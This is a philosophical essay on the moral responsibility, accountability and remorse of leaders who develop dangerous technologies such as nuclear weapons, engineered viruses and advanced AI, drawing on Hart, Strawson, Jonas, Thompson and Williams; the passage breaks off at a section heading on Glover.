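# Moral responsibility and remorse among leaders who develop high-risk technologies

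## What it means to hold a technology leader responsible

Moral responsibility for dangerous technology concerns what the people who direct its development owe to those it may harm, and what others may fairly demand of them if harm occurs. Deborah Johnson, in *Responsibility*, notes that the question became prominent with the atomic bomb and then with civilian nuclear power, and that it persists for biological weapons and genetic engineering. A few people make decisions that may harm many others who never agreed to the risk. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an unusual case because some of the people building it also warn that it could end in catastrophe.

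In October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, in the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in the one that Meta, the owner of Facebook, published before it went public.

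The length of a company's risk warnings proves little about anyone's conscience, because companies that sell shares have to disclose what might hurt their investors. The warnings are also written for investors, who can decline to buy, rather than for the people a catastrophe would kill, who have no such choice.

OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, holds a similar position. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people, and called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a years-old pattern in which the laboratories kept warning about AI while the business of building it grew.

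Leaders who keep building a technology they consider dangerous need not be hypocrites, since they can consistently think it right to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He answers that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it, so a careful company can lower the risk for everyone. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), describes the dilemma that not building AI forgoes its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless". Surgeons also perform operations they know to be dangerous, but they ask for the patient's consent first.

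Here, a leader is anyone with the power to start, stop or redirect the work, whatever their title. That includes a chief executive, the scientific director of a weapons laboratory and the minister who pays for it. It excludes the engineer who can only do the task or resign, although she has responsibilities of her own. Leaders hold this power in different degrees. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei used some of his in November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time mainly to improve security and alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. An ordinary engineer could not have ordered even this short delay.

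A high-risk technology is one whose failure or misuse could kill many people or cause irreversible harm. Nuclear weapons meet both criteria. An engineered virus that nobody could contain after its release would meet the second, even if it had not yet killed anyone.

### Four senses of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" is ambiguous. In 1967, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses his ship. Hart used "responsible" in a different sense in almost every sentence of the story. The table sets out four senses that matter for leaders.

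| Term | Meaning | Hart's captain |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring an outcome about, whether or not one was at fault | His drinking lost the ship, though he blames the winter storms |
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a position | As captain he must keep passengers and crew safe |
| Accountability | Being open to justified blame, or to a demand for an answer, for what one did | He bears the moral blame for the deaths |
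| Legal liability | Being subject to legal penalties or a duty to compensate | The courts hold him criminally responsible for negligence and civilly responsible for the losses |

Hart classified responsibility a little differently. He grouped moral and legal liability together and treated capacity, the power to understand and control what one does, as a separate category. When people said the captain was insane and the doctors disagreed, they were disputing his capacity. Capacity appears again below as a condition for blame.

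A person or company can be responsible in any one of these four senses without being responsible in the others. Suppose that a tank at a chemical plant bursts and the gas kills forty people in the next town. A technician had opened a valve as the procedure required, and the pressure rose too far because a gauge had a hidden fault. She is causally responsible for the deaths, but nobody can fairly blame her. The chief executive started that morning. She has the role responsibility because safety is her job, but she has not yet had time to do anything well or badly. Her predecessor, who retired the night before, had read a warning about the gauges and ignored it because new ones would have cost him his bonus. The new gauges had the same hidden fault, so his decision made no difference to the deaths. He is still accountable for that decision, and if the townspeople ask him why he ignored the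 warning, he has no good answer. A holding company that bought the site a month ago and takes no part in running it must compensate the families under a strict-liability law, which requires payment without proof of fault.

In a real accident, the old chief executive's neglect would usually be among the causes, and a court might punish him as well. But the invented case shows that evidence for one kind of responsibility is not necessarily evidence for another. It also shows why causation alone does not identify a culprit. The maker of the gauge helped to cause the deaths, and so did the planners who allowed houses beside the fence. To narrow the list, investigators ask which of these people had a duty to prevent the accident.

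Hart held that such duties attach to "a distinctive place or office in a social organization", and he applied this loosely. If two friends on a climbing trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role responsibility. A soldier whose officer tells him to pick up a piece of litter also has a duty, but Hart would not call it a responsibility, because responsibilities are fairly complex and need care over a long time. Running a laboratory clearly meets this description. Karin Boxer, writing in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, thinks Hart should also have counted "moral agent" as a role, one that every normal adult holds for life and that carries a duty to keep one's own actions within morality. If she is right, a leader cannot shed all duties by pointing to a job description or by leaving the job.

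Hart uses the word in one more way in his story, when he writes that the captain "was not a responsible person". For Hart, a responsible person takes duties seriously, thinks about them and makes real efforts to fulfil them. Boxer treats this as a separate sense because its opposite is "irresponsible", and only someone who has responsibilities can be irresponsible about them. Amodei uses the word in this sense when he writes of the "responsible practices" that Anthropic hopes other companies will copy. A company may deserve this praise for how it works and still have to answer for the effects of that work.

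Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that answering for one's actions is a larger part of accountability than Hart allowed. Following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, Gardner complains that Hart thought too much about blame, and treats the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?" as a reasoning being as more basic. People can answer it with a justification or an excuse. Someone who offers a justification claims to have had good enough reasons for the act. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was unjustified, but claims to have had good reason to be as frightened, angry or confused as he was. A man who says that the wind blew him sideways does neither, because he explains his movement as he would an object's. By this standard, Amodei's essays are an attempted justification. They may fail to justify his conduct, but anyone who publishes a justification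 accepts that the public may ask for one.

### Looking back and looking forward

People use these terms to ask who was at fault for past harm and who should make amends, but also to ask who must do what to prevent future harm. On the morning after the gas leak, the new chief executive bears no blame for it but has more to do than anyone else to prevent further harm.

Some philosophers would make forward-looking responsibility fundamental. On the view that Johnson describes, a society calls people responsible, and blames them, in order to pressure them to behave well. She objects that this loses something central, the sense that being human involves carrying the weight of one's actions. The objection has force, since we do not normally think that a dead tyrant stops being guilty once blaming him has no further use. With high-risk technology, however, forward-looking responsibility takes priority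 in practice. Nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction, and after a sufficiently bad accident there may be no inquiry. Society therefore has to rely mainly on duties to prevent harm, and others can judge whether a leader has met those duties before any harm occurs.

### Control and knowledge

Before blaming someone for a harm, most philosophers require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds the same two conditions in Hart, who describes them as the capacity to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour, and traces the idea back to Aristotle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions, but two of them, influence over the outcome and freedom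 to choose, are both about control. A plant technician who controlled a valve but could not have known that opening it would cause harm is therefore not to blame. The person must also have done something wrong, which is why we do not blame a careful surgeon when harm results from a known risk that the patient accepted.

Complicated machines make the knowledge condition harder to apply. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with safety, so she missed the one occasion that mattered. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did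 not object because they assumed the cruiser's more sophisticated defence system had given its crew better information. These people had the relevant facts in front of them, or close by, but their experience of the machine led them to disregard what they saw.

Negligence is also harder to judge when a technology is new, because what a person should have known depends partly on what the field has learned, and pioneers can plead that it had learned very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a programmer who released an early computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself. It spread much faster than he expected. Hardly anyone had experience with such programs at the time, so it is unclear whether he was negligent, though nobody would accept that excuse today.

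AI executives have largely given up the plea of ignorance. They cannot know the exact course of a future accident, but they have described the kinds of accident in print and at length. Control is the harder condition to establish. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that as people lose the ability to control what complex computer systems do, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for it. He called the result a responsibility gap. Anthropic's disclosures point towards such a gap. The company told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Ortutay, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline", according to Nolan. However, even if Hart's captain was too drunk to steer by the time the storm came, he is not excused, because he was sober when he began to drink. A leader who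 foresees a loss of control and goes ahead is in a comparable position, unless there was a good enough reason to go ahead.

### Feelings as part of accountability

The discussion of responsibility so far has not required anyone to feel anything. P. F. Strawson argued in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" that holding people responsible consists mostly of feelings and attitudes towards them. He began from the way people respond to one another, whereas other philosophers had been trying to decide whether anyone is really free, as if ordinary blame had to wait until they knew. As Holton puts it in the lecture notes *Free Will X*, if somebody pushes you over you will be resentful as well as angry. Nobody resents a falling branch, because resentment is a response to the ill will or disregard that we see in what another person did. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. He contrasted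 them with the objective attitude, in which we treat a person as something to manage, cure or avoid.

The reactive attitudes come in three kinds, according to a study guide from the Open University. People feel resentment when others wrong them and indignation when others wrong someone else. They direct the third kind at themselves, when they feel guilty towards those they have wronged or feel bound to treat them better. Strawson thought the three belong together. We demand a certain regard from others, both for ourselves and for third parties, and we demand it from ourselves. Someone who resented every slight but never felt guilt would lack part of ordinary moral life.

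The control and knowledge conditions fit naturally into this picture. Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "she was pushed" remove resentment by showing that the act expressed no ill will, and we go on treating the person as one of us. "He is only a child" instead moves us towards the objective attitude. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist, someone who defends a practice partly by its results, as well as a naturalist about human feeling. On that reading, resentment and guilt are defensible partly because they help to make people behave better. Whether they do so among the heads of large organisations is an empirical question.

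If feelings are part of how people hold one another responsible, then guilt and related feelings are part of how a person holds himself responsible. This can be called "emotional accountability", a working label rather than an established term in philosophy or law. It means owning one's part in a harm through fitting feelings, such as remorse, and through the acts they lead to. The feelings must be fitting because feelings can be mistaken, and because regret, guilt and remorse each suit a different kind of involvement. The definition includes acts because a leader who speaks movingly of his anguish but changes nothing has taken little responsibility for the harm.

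Emotional accountability can also vary independently of the other four senses. The technician may be unable to sleep for years, while the retired chief executive may sleep soundly. Most people would find something wrong in his case and something sad, perhaps also admirable, in hers. Amodei's "haunting question" is evidence that he has examined his own choice of work, but he raises it in an essay written to win support for legislation. It also concerns a risk rather than a harm already done. Remorse is a response to a wrong one has committed, and Amodei does not say that he has committed one.

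Leading work of this kind raises three questions. The first is who is responsible, and in what sense, when hundreds of people build something and one of them could have stopped it. The second is what that person should feel, especially if the decision was defensible or the disaster never came. The third is whether that feeling matters to anyone else. The families in the town by the plant may care a great deal whether the man who put the warning in a drawer is sorry, while a regulator may care only about the gauges.

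## Do leaders of organisations building dangerous technology bear special responsibility?

Everyone has a duty not to endanger others carelessly. People who say that leaders bear special responsibility claim more than this. They think that a leader's duties are stricter than those of an employee or an investor, and that a leader who breaks them deserves more blame. The argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders have more control than anyone else over whether and how their organisation builds the technology.
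2. They know more than almost anyone about its dangers, or could easily find out.
3. They took the role freely and profit from it.
4. They expose people to the danger who never agreed to it.
5. Anyone in such a position owes stricter duties of care to the people exposed, and deserves greater blame for breaking them.
6. So leaders of organisations that build dangerous technology bear special responsibility for the harm it may do.

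Premises 1 to 4 are factual claims, and they are not true of every leader. A minister may fund a weapons programme that she barely understands, and the director of a charitable laboratory may earn little from its work. Premise 5 is a moral claim, and it does not specify how many of the four facts must hold before the stricter duties apply.

### Which premises carry the argument

Leaders can have strict duties even if they did not choose the job and do not profit from it. Suppose a government at war drafts a physicist to run a weapons laboratory on a soldier's pay. She still must not store plutonium carelessly beside a town. Free choice and profit mainly weaken a leader's excuses, because a well-paid volunteer has little reason to complain that the duties are a burden, and can resign if they are.

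Knowledge on its own creates only a modest duty. A retired engineer who learns that a dam is about to fail has a duty to warn the people downstream, but she is not responsible for the dam. Control on its own creates a somewhat greater duty. A man who inherits a locked warehouse has a duty to find out what is in it, but he is not to blame if explosives inside it go off on the day he gets the keys.

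Exposing people to risk without their consent comes closest to justifying special responsibility on its own. A driver owes care to pedestrians simply because he puts them at risk, whatever he earns and however little he knows about engines. But the engineers who build a dangerous technology and the investors who fund it expose the same people, so exposure does not explain why leaders should owe more. The difference is that leaders also have the power to reduce or end the risk. Having that power while imposing a risk on people who did not accept it is enough to justify stricter duties. Greater blame also requires knowledge, or ignorance that is itself a fault.

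People exposed to a technology's risks do not all have the same claims on its developers. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, asks when the developer of an AI assistant owes its users the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a trustee who must act in another person's interest. Developers decide how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users cannot check those decisions but come to rely on them over months. Lange argues that control over someone's vital interests does not by itself create fiduciary duties, since employers have such control over their employees without becoming their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, which it can do through the product's design, for example by selling an assistant that presents itself as an attentive companion.

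On this account, a developer can wrong its users without harming them. However, it has made no commitment to a farmer who has never used an AI model and would die in a catastrophe caused by one, so she cannot demand its loyalty. She can still demand that it not endanger her life without a very good reason, a claim that requires no prior relationship between them.

### Jonas on power and fear

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that power is enough to create a duty. Earlier moral theories could take humanity's survival for granted because nobody had the means to end it. Modern technology provided those means and extended the effects of present choices to people not yet born.

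Jonas modelled responsibility on the care of children. In his view, parents are responsible for a child because it is helpless and in their power, even though it has made no bargain with them and can give them nothing in return. Moser (2016), in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of an older picture in which the weak had to justify themselves to God, the sovereign or the law. In Jonas's ethics, the powerful have to justify themselves to the vulnerable.

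Daniel Chernilo's chapter on Jonas, *Responsibility*, traces the argument behind the model in roughly four steps. Living things strive to stay alive, so their own existence has value for them. Having purposes is better than having none, so this value is objective and we ought to protect it. Only human beings can take responsibility for other life, and for Jonas "the mere capacity is the sufficient condition" for having that responsibility. The amount and kind of responsibility each of us has depend on how much power we hold.

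Many philosophers reject the move from what living things want to what we ought to do. Chernilo finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in this appeal to nature. Jonas himself conceded in an endnote that his starting point "exploits a spontaneous preference" (Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). But a reader who already believes that other people matter does not need Jonas's metaphysics.

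Jonas's step from capacity to duty is harder to accept. Most people with savings could pay for a stranger's operation, but few of us think this alone obliges them to. Parents have more than the capacity to help, since the child is already in their care. Jonas's argument therefore works best for people who have put others in their power by their own actions. Someone who builds a machine that could kill millions has done this, so the argument fits her better than the ordinary citizens Jonas also wanted to reach.

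Jonas added a rule for deciding under uncertainty. He argued that because forecasts about powerful technology are unreliable and everyone may be at risk, we should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He based the rule on the axiom that nobody may ever make the existence or essence of humanity "a stake in the hazards of action".

Jonas also thought that following the rule requires a certain kind of feeling. We fear nuclear war without effort because we fear a violent death, but we do not naturally fear for people who will live after us. He therefore held that we have a duty to imagine what might happen to them and a further duty to let the thought move us. This is something like emotional accountability, except that it comes before the harm, while emotional accountability usually concerns harm already done.

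The main objection is that the rule forbids too much, because almost any invention can be linked to some imagined disaster. The rule can also forbid every option at once. Amodei's case for building AI includes its own prophecy of doom, in which careful companies hold back and authoritarian powers build it first. If building and abstaining both end in catastrophe on some forecast, a rule that favours the worse forecast cannot guide the choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this complaint about strong versions of the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against serious harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the principle's foundations.

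The axiom covers only threats to humanity as a whole, so it does not rule out a new drug or a faster train. Jonas also said that imagined disasters serve "not as proofs but as illustrations", which help us discover what we care about. These points answer part of the objection, but they do not help when two courses of action each carry some risk of extinction, because the rule gives no way to compare the probabilities.

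A leader who wants to take such a risk still bears a burden of proof. She must look for the worst credible forecast and answer it, not just describe the benefits. She must also not mock people whose warnings fail to come true, because the purpose of a warning is to prevent the disaster. In a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Jonas called it "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists afterwards because things went well.

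### Many hands

Leaders may have less control than they appear to from outside. Large organisations make decisions through hundreds of people, and the person at the top sees only summaries of what they do. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, because many officials contribute to a policy in many ways and it is therefore difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

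The Therac-25 radiation machine is a standard example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes of its accidents included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up on accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, since each failure might have been harmless without the others.

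Braham and van Hees distinguish responsibility voids from fragmented responsibility. In a void, several people's actions combine to produce a harm for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, some of them are responsible, but for different features of the harm. For example, one manager at an AI company might approve a weak safety test and another might bring the launch forward. Each is responsible for something, but neither may be responsible for everything that follows. Many industrial accidents look more like fragmented responsibility than a void, so there are still many people to question about their part in the harm.

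In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three are habits of the industry and its customers:

- People accept bugs as an unavoidable feature of large software systems, so nobody has to answer for a particular one.
- People blame the computer, as if it had made the decision.
- Companies claim ownership of their software while their licence agreements disclaim responsibility for how well it works.

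The head of an AI company can make all four claims: thousands of people built the model, every model makes mistakes, the model did it, and the user accepted the terms. Some of these may be true. Nissenbaum complained that people too easily accept such claims as reasons to hold nobody accountable.

She also distinguished accountability from liability. People trying to establish liability look for someone to pay, and once they have found that person they can let everyone else go. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, so it does not shrink when more people share it. Without a culture that recognises this, people lower down often take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a pilot or operator who is blamed for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

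### Thompson's reply

In *The Problem of Many Hands*, Thompson (2004) defends personal responsibility. He argues that an official is responsible for an outcome insofar as she helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects two common solutions to the problem, blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming the organisation as a whole.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies this test to oil spills, bank failures and terrorist attacks. An official can be responsible for a disaster without being its only or largest cause. The head of an oil company may have contributed less to a spill than the crew on the rig, but if she neglected her duty, we may reasonably call her neglect one of its most important causes. Describing the outcome precisely also helps to identify who is responsible for what. Even if nobody is responsible for all the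 damage from a spill, a few identifiable people may be responsible for skipping the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson also rejects the replaceability argument, the defence that someone else would have done the same, because it would excuse everyone in turn.

Compulsion seldom excuses officials either. When they say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they disliked their options. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deeper and riskier water, for instance, but they could still have insisted on more spending on safety. An AI executive who says that competition forces her to release a model is in a similar position. The competition may be real, and a fair judge should consider it, but she still chooses how long to test the model and whether to tell the public what the tests found.

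Thompson accepts that even if we blame every individual as much as each deserves, the total blame may fall far short of the harm. He therefore asks who designed the organisation, and who had the knowledge and authority to fix its defects but did not. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Restoring Responsibility*, Thompson assigns "major responsibility" to the designers of institutions, though even junior officials bear some.

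The best answer to the many-hands objection, where leaders are concerned, is that they set the conditions under which others decide. A chief executive cannot read every line of code, but she decides who may stop a launch, whether the safety team reports to the head of sales, and what earns people a bonus. If she strongly rewards speed, she knows roughly what sort of mistake will follow, even if she cannot predict which employee will make it. The premise about control should therefore be that leaders control how the organisation makes its decisions, since they often do not control each decision.

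For the future, Thompson wants organisations to appoint specific people to watch for structural faults, so that everyone knows in advance whom to blame if those faults aren't corrected. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because people often learn how an organisation really works by making friends there. Thompson acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve the problem of many hands.

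Sometimes people also choose not to look for the individuals involved. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 said it did not aim "to assign individual blame". One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Avoiding such a list may have been politically sensible, but it does not show that the individuals were impossible to find.

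Nobody writes down in advance what a machine-learning model will do, which seems to make responsibility harder to trace. Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that people still make deliberate choices at every stage. Someone chooses the objective the system learns to pursue, and others choose its training data, customers and safeguards, and how closely to monitor it after release. Hilbert gives the example of an American health-care algorithm whose designers used past spending on patients as a stand-in for how ill they were. As a result, the Black patients who received extra care were sicker than the White patients who did. Nobody intended this, but the choice of objective could still be traced to people.

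Hilbert would judge each person's degree of responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result was. This rules out the claim that "the computer did it". It is less helpful for judging leaders, because a person can choose an objective without foreseeing what a system will do to achieve it. Hilbert also grants that how to divide responsibility among many contributors is still an open question.

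### When ignorance is an excuse

The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that ignorance excuses much more often than people suppose. On their view, someone who does wrong without realising it is to blame only if she is to blame for not realising it. She is to blame for that ignorance only if it came from some earlier fault, such as throwing away a report she should have read. If she didn't know at the time that throwing it away was wrong, the same question arises about that ignorance. The regress can end only at a moment when she knowingly did wrong.

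Philosophers call this kind of reasoning tracing. Most people accept it in cases like that of Hart's captain, who was sober when he began to drink. Zimmerman and Rosen add that blame must reach back to a knowing fault, and Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame, because such faults are hard to identify. The argument also applies to moral ignorance. It implies that an executive who sincerely but mistakenly believes that her technology's benefits justify the danger is blameless if she came to believe it without knowingly doing anything wrong.

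In a hypothetical case, a company engineers a virus that carries gene therapy into patients' cells. Its chief executive never commissions a test of whether the virus can spread between people. It does, several hundred people die, and she truthfully says she did not know that it could spread.

Suppose first that she suspected what the test would show, and kept it off the agenda so that she could deny knowledge later. Zimmerman and Rosen can blame her as readily as anyone else can, because she knowingly avoided the truth. Suppose instead that she meant to order the test, knew that she should, and put it off before a product launch until she forgot. Her ignorance still traces back to a knowing fault, but a small one. It is unclear whether people like her are to blame for all the harm that results or only for the earlier lapse. Holly Smith raised this puzzle in 1983 with the case of a doctor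 who injures a baby because he has not kept up with his medical journals.

In the most difficult version, the executive never thinks of a test. She came from finance and assumed that the scientists had dealt with it. She never knowingly did wrong, so Zimmerman and Rosen have to excuse her completely. It is hard to believe that she is blameless, because she accepted a job in which asking about testing was her duty, and she had the staff and the money to get an answer.

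William FitzPatrick defends this reaction. He argues that a person is to blame for her ignorance when we could reasonably have expected her to avoid it, given her abilities and opportunities, and she failed to because of faults such as arrogance or laziness. The regress never starts, because her failure to ask is itself a ground for blame. Thompson applies a similar standard to officials. Ignorance excuses them only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent, and what counts as negligent depends partly on how much is at stake. We need not show that an executive could have foreseen the exact mistake, only that she should have known mistakes of that kind were probable.

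This amounts to a duty to investigate, which grows with the power to do harm. An introduction to Jonas's essay *Technology and Responsibility* similarly concludes from his work that people must strive for knowledge "adequate to the causal power of human action". The duty has limits. If the executive had commissioned the best test available and it had missed the danger, she would have a good excuse. If she had ordered no test but every possible test would have missed the danger, she would be accountable for failing to test, though that failure would not have caused the deaths.

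Zimmerman and Rosen are more persuasive about moral ignorance. Some leaders read the warnings, pay for the tests, and still sincerely conclude that they should go ahead. Calling such a person negligent may be unfair even if she is wrong. But how she reached her conclusion matters, which makes the profit premise more important than it first seemed. A person who will become rich if a belief is true, or if others think it is, has a strong reason to distrust her confidence in it and to seek out someone who disagrees.

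### Governments and the Delphi study

Another objection is that preventing catastrophe is the job of governments, even though leaders have control and knowledge. Voters can remove a government that takes too many risks with their lives, but they can't remove a chief executive. Only a government can bind all the companies at once, whereas a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals while everyone shares the benefit of its caution.

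These are good reasons for governments to act, but they do not release companies from their own duties. A factory owner who poisons a river cannot defend himself by saying that the inspectors should have stopped him, even if they should have. Regulators of a new technology also depend on its developers for much of what they know about it, and companies that lobby for weak rules can hardly use those rules as an excuse. The objection is right that a leader cannot always do alone what a law could do, so part of her responsibility is to support rules that would bind her own company.

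Many specialists in AI risk also think that governments and developers are both responsible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, in which participants answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants rated whichever of 24 kinds of AI risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. They scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible for addressing the risk) to 5 (primarily responsible).

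Developers of general-purpose AI received a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. Governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, received the same scores on most risks. Members of the public and others affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Some participants considered governments the most responsible. "It ultimately falls on them to protect the public," one wrote. Another wrote that they could not "overstate" how much more responsible the "upstream" actors were.

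The results are evidence of what these experts believe, and several features of the study limit even that evidence. The experts chose to take part, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey. The researchers also defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence but asked for a single score, so a high score for developers may mean that they are able to fix the problem, that they ought to, or that they are causing it. Participants rated types of organisation, so the study did not directly measure their views on chief executives.

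The experts may be wrong about who is responsible, because knowing how an AI model might fail does not make someone an authority on what people owe one another. Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that more data would not resolve it. The scores are consistent with the argument about control and exposure, but they cannot replace it. Given these scores, though, AI executives can no longer say that nobody expected developers to deal with these risks.

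### Unelected guardians

Telling leaders that they bear special responsibility is meant to restrain them, but it may also flatter them. An executive who often hears that the fate of humanity depends on her may conclude that she is the right person to decide it. She may then withhold information from the public, believing this is for its own good, or rush development because she trusts herself more than her rivals.

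Jonas's own work gives grounds for this worry. He feared ecological disaster so much that he discussed whether preventing it might require a well-meaning tyranny, and even a "noble lie", Plato's term for a falsehood that rulers tell for the good of the city. Critics have called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen defends him by arguing that he meant these passages to frighten readers into changing course freely while they still could. Even if Dinneen is right, the parental model makes the mistake easy to make. Parents may decide for a small child because the child cannot, but adults whom a technology endangers can speak for themselves.

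A leader's special responsibility to protect people does not give her a right to rule them. Even a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and technology leaders have a weaker claim to act without it, since one complaint against them is that they expose people to danger without giving them a say. An executive who secretly decides what is best for those people makes that wrong worse. Her duties are to tell them about the danger, let outsiders check her claims, accept limits set by others, and stop if she cannot justify going on.

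Some cases will be hard, such as when a government orders a company to remove a safeguard. A leader who refuses may be going against an elected authority, but she would need a mandate only to impose the risk, which she is refusing to do.

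## The defence that someone else would build it anyway

A leader may accept that she has strict duties to the people she endangers and still say that refusing to build would protect none of them, because someone else would build the same thing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has offered this excuse for his own work. Thompson's objection, that it would excuse everyone in turn, is a good reason to distrust it but does not tell us which premise is false. In its simplest form, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

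1. If I refuse to build this technology, someone else will build it just as soon.
2. Their version will be just as dangerous as mine.
3. So refusing would not make anyone safer.
4. Building something is wrong only if refusing would have turned out better.
5. So it is not wrong for me to build it.

The claim that someone else would build the technology anyway can be called the no-difference defence. People often confuse it with a stronger claim, the safer-hands defence, which holds that taking part lowers the danger because the other builder would be more careless. If that is true, taking part may even be a duty. Amodei's case for Anthropic is a safer-hands defence.

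The two defences are incompatible, because one depends on a replacement doing the job just as the leader does and the other on the replacement doing it worse. A chief executive who takes credit for making the industry safer cannot also say that her company's conduct makes no difference.

### George and the keener chemist

The best-known test case comes from Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no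 scruples who would push the research along faster. He approached George partly because this rival alarms him.

A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness or suffering they lead to, will tell George to take the job because his family gains and the weapons arrive later. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and that utilitarians reach it too easily. They leave out the idea that a person answers for his own acts in a way that he does not answer for anyone else's. For them, a harm George fails to prevent counts exactly as much as one he causes.

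Williams connects this idea with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is a commitment he takes seriously as part of what his life is about. The utilitarian treats it as one preference to add to everyone else's, and asks him to drop it because another chemist would pursue the work more keenly. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity "in the most literal sense", because it separates him from the convictions that his actions come from. Including George's misery in the calculation would not meet this objection, because his distress expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, and it makes little sense to weigh it as if it were a headache.

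Williams thinks integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon a captain who is about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He suggests it may matter that the captives are standing in front of Jim, whereas George's possible victims are hypothetical or far away. Jonas, who argued that we have a duty to imagine distant victims, would have distrusted that distinction.

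George's integrity gives him a reason to refuse because he already opposes the work, so his case applies to fewer leaders than it may seem to. A chief executive who has wanted to build AI since she was a student has no such commitment to betray, and her integrity may even give her a reason to build it. The simpler idea that people are responsible for their own acts still applies to her. If her product kills people, her company has killed them, even if a rival was ready to do the same.

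More people also notice what the head of a leading company decides than would notice George's choice. Williams notes that an act can influence others by precedent, depending on how public it is and on the status of the person who does it. He sets this effect aside for George because hardly anyone would notice his choice.

### Glover's analysis

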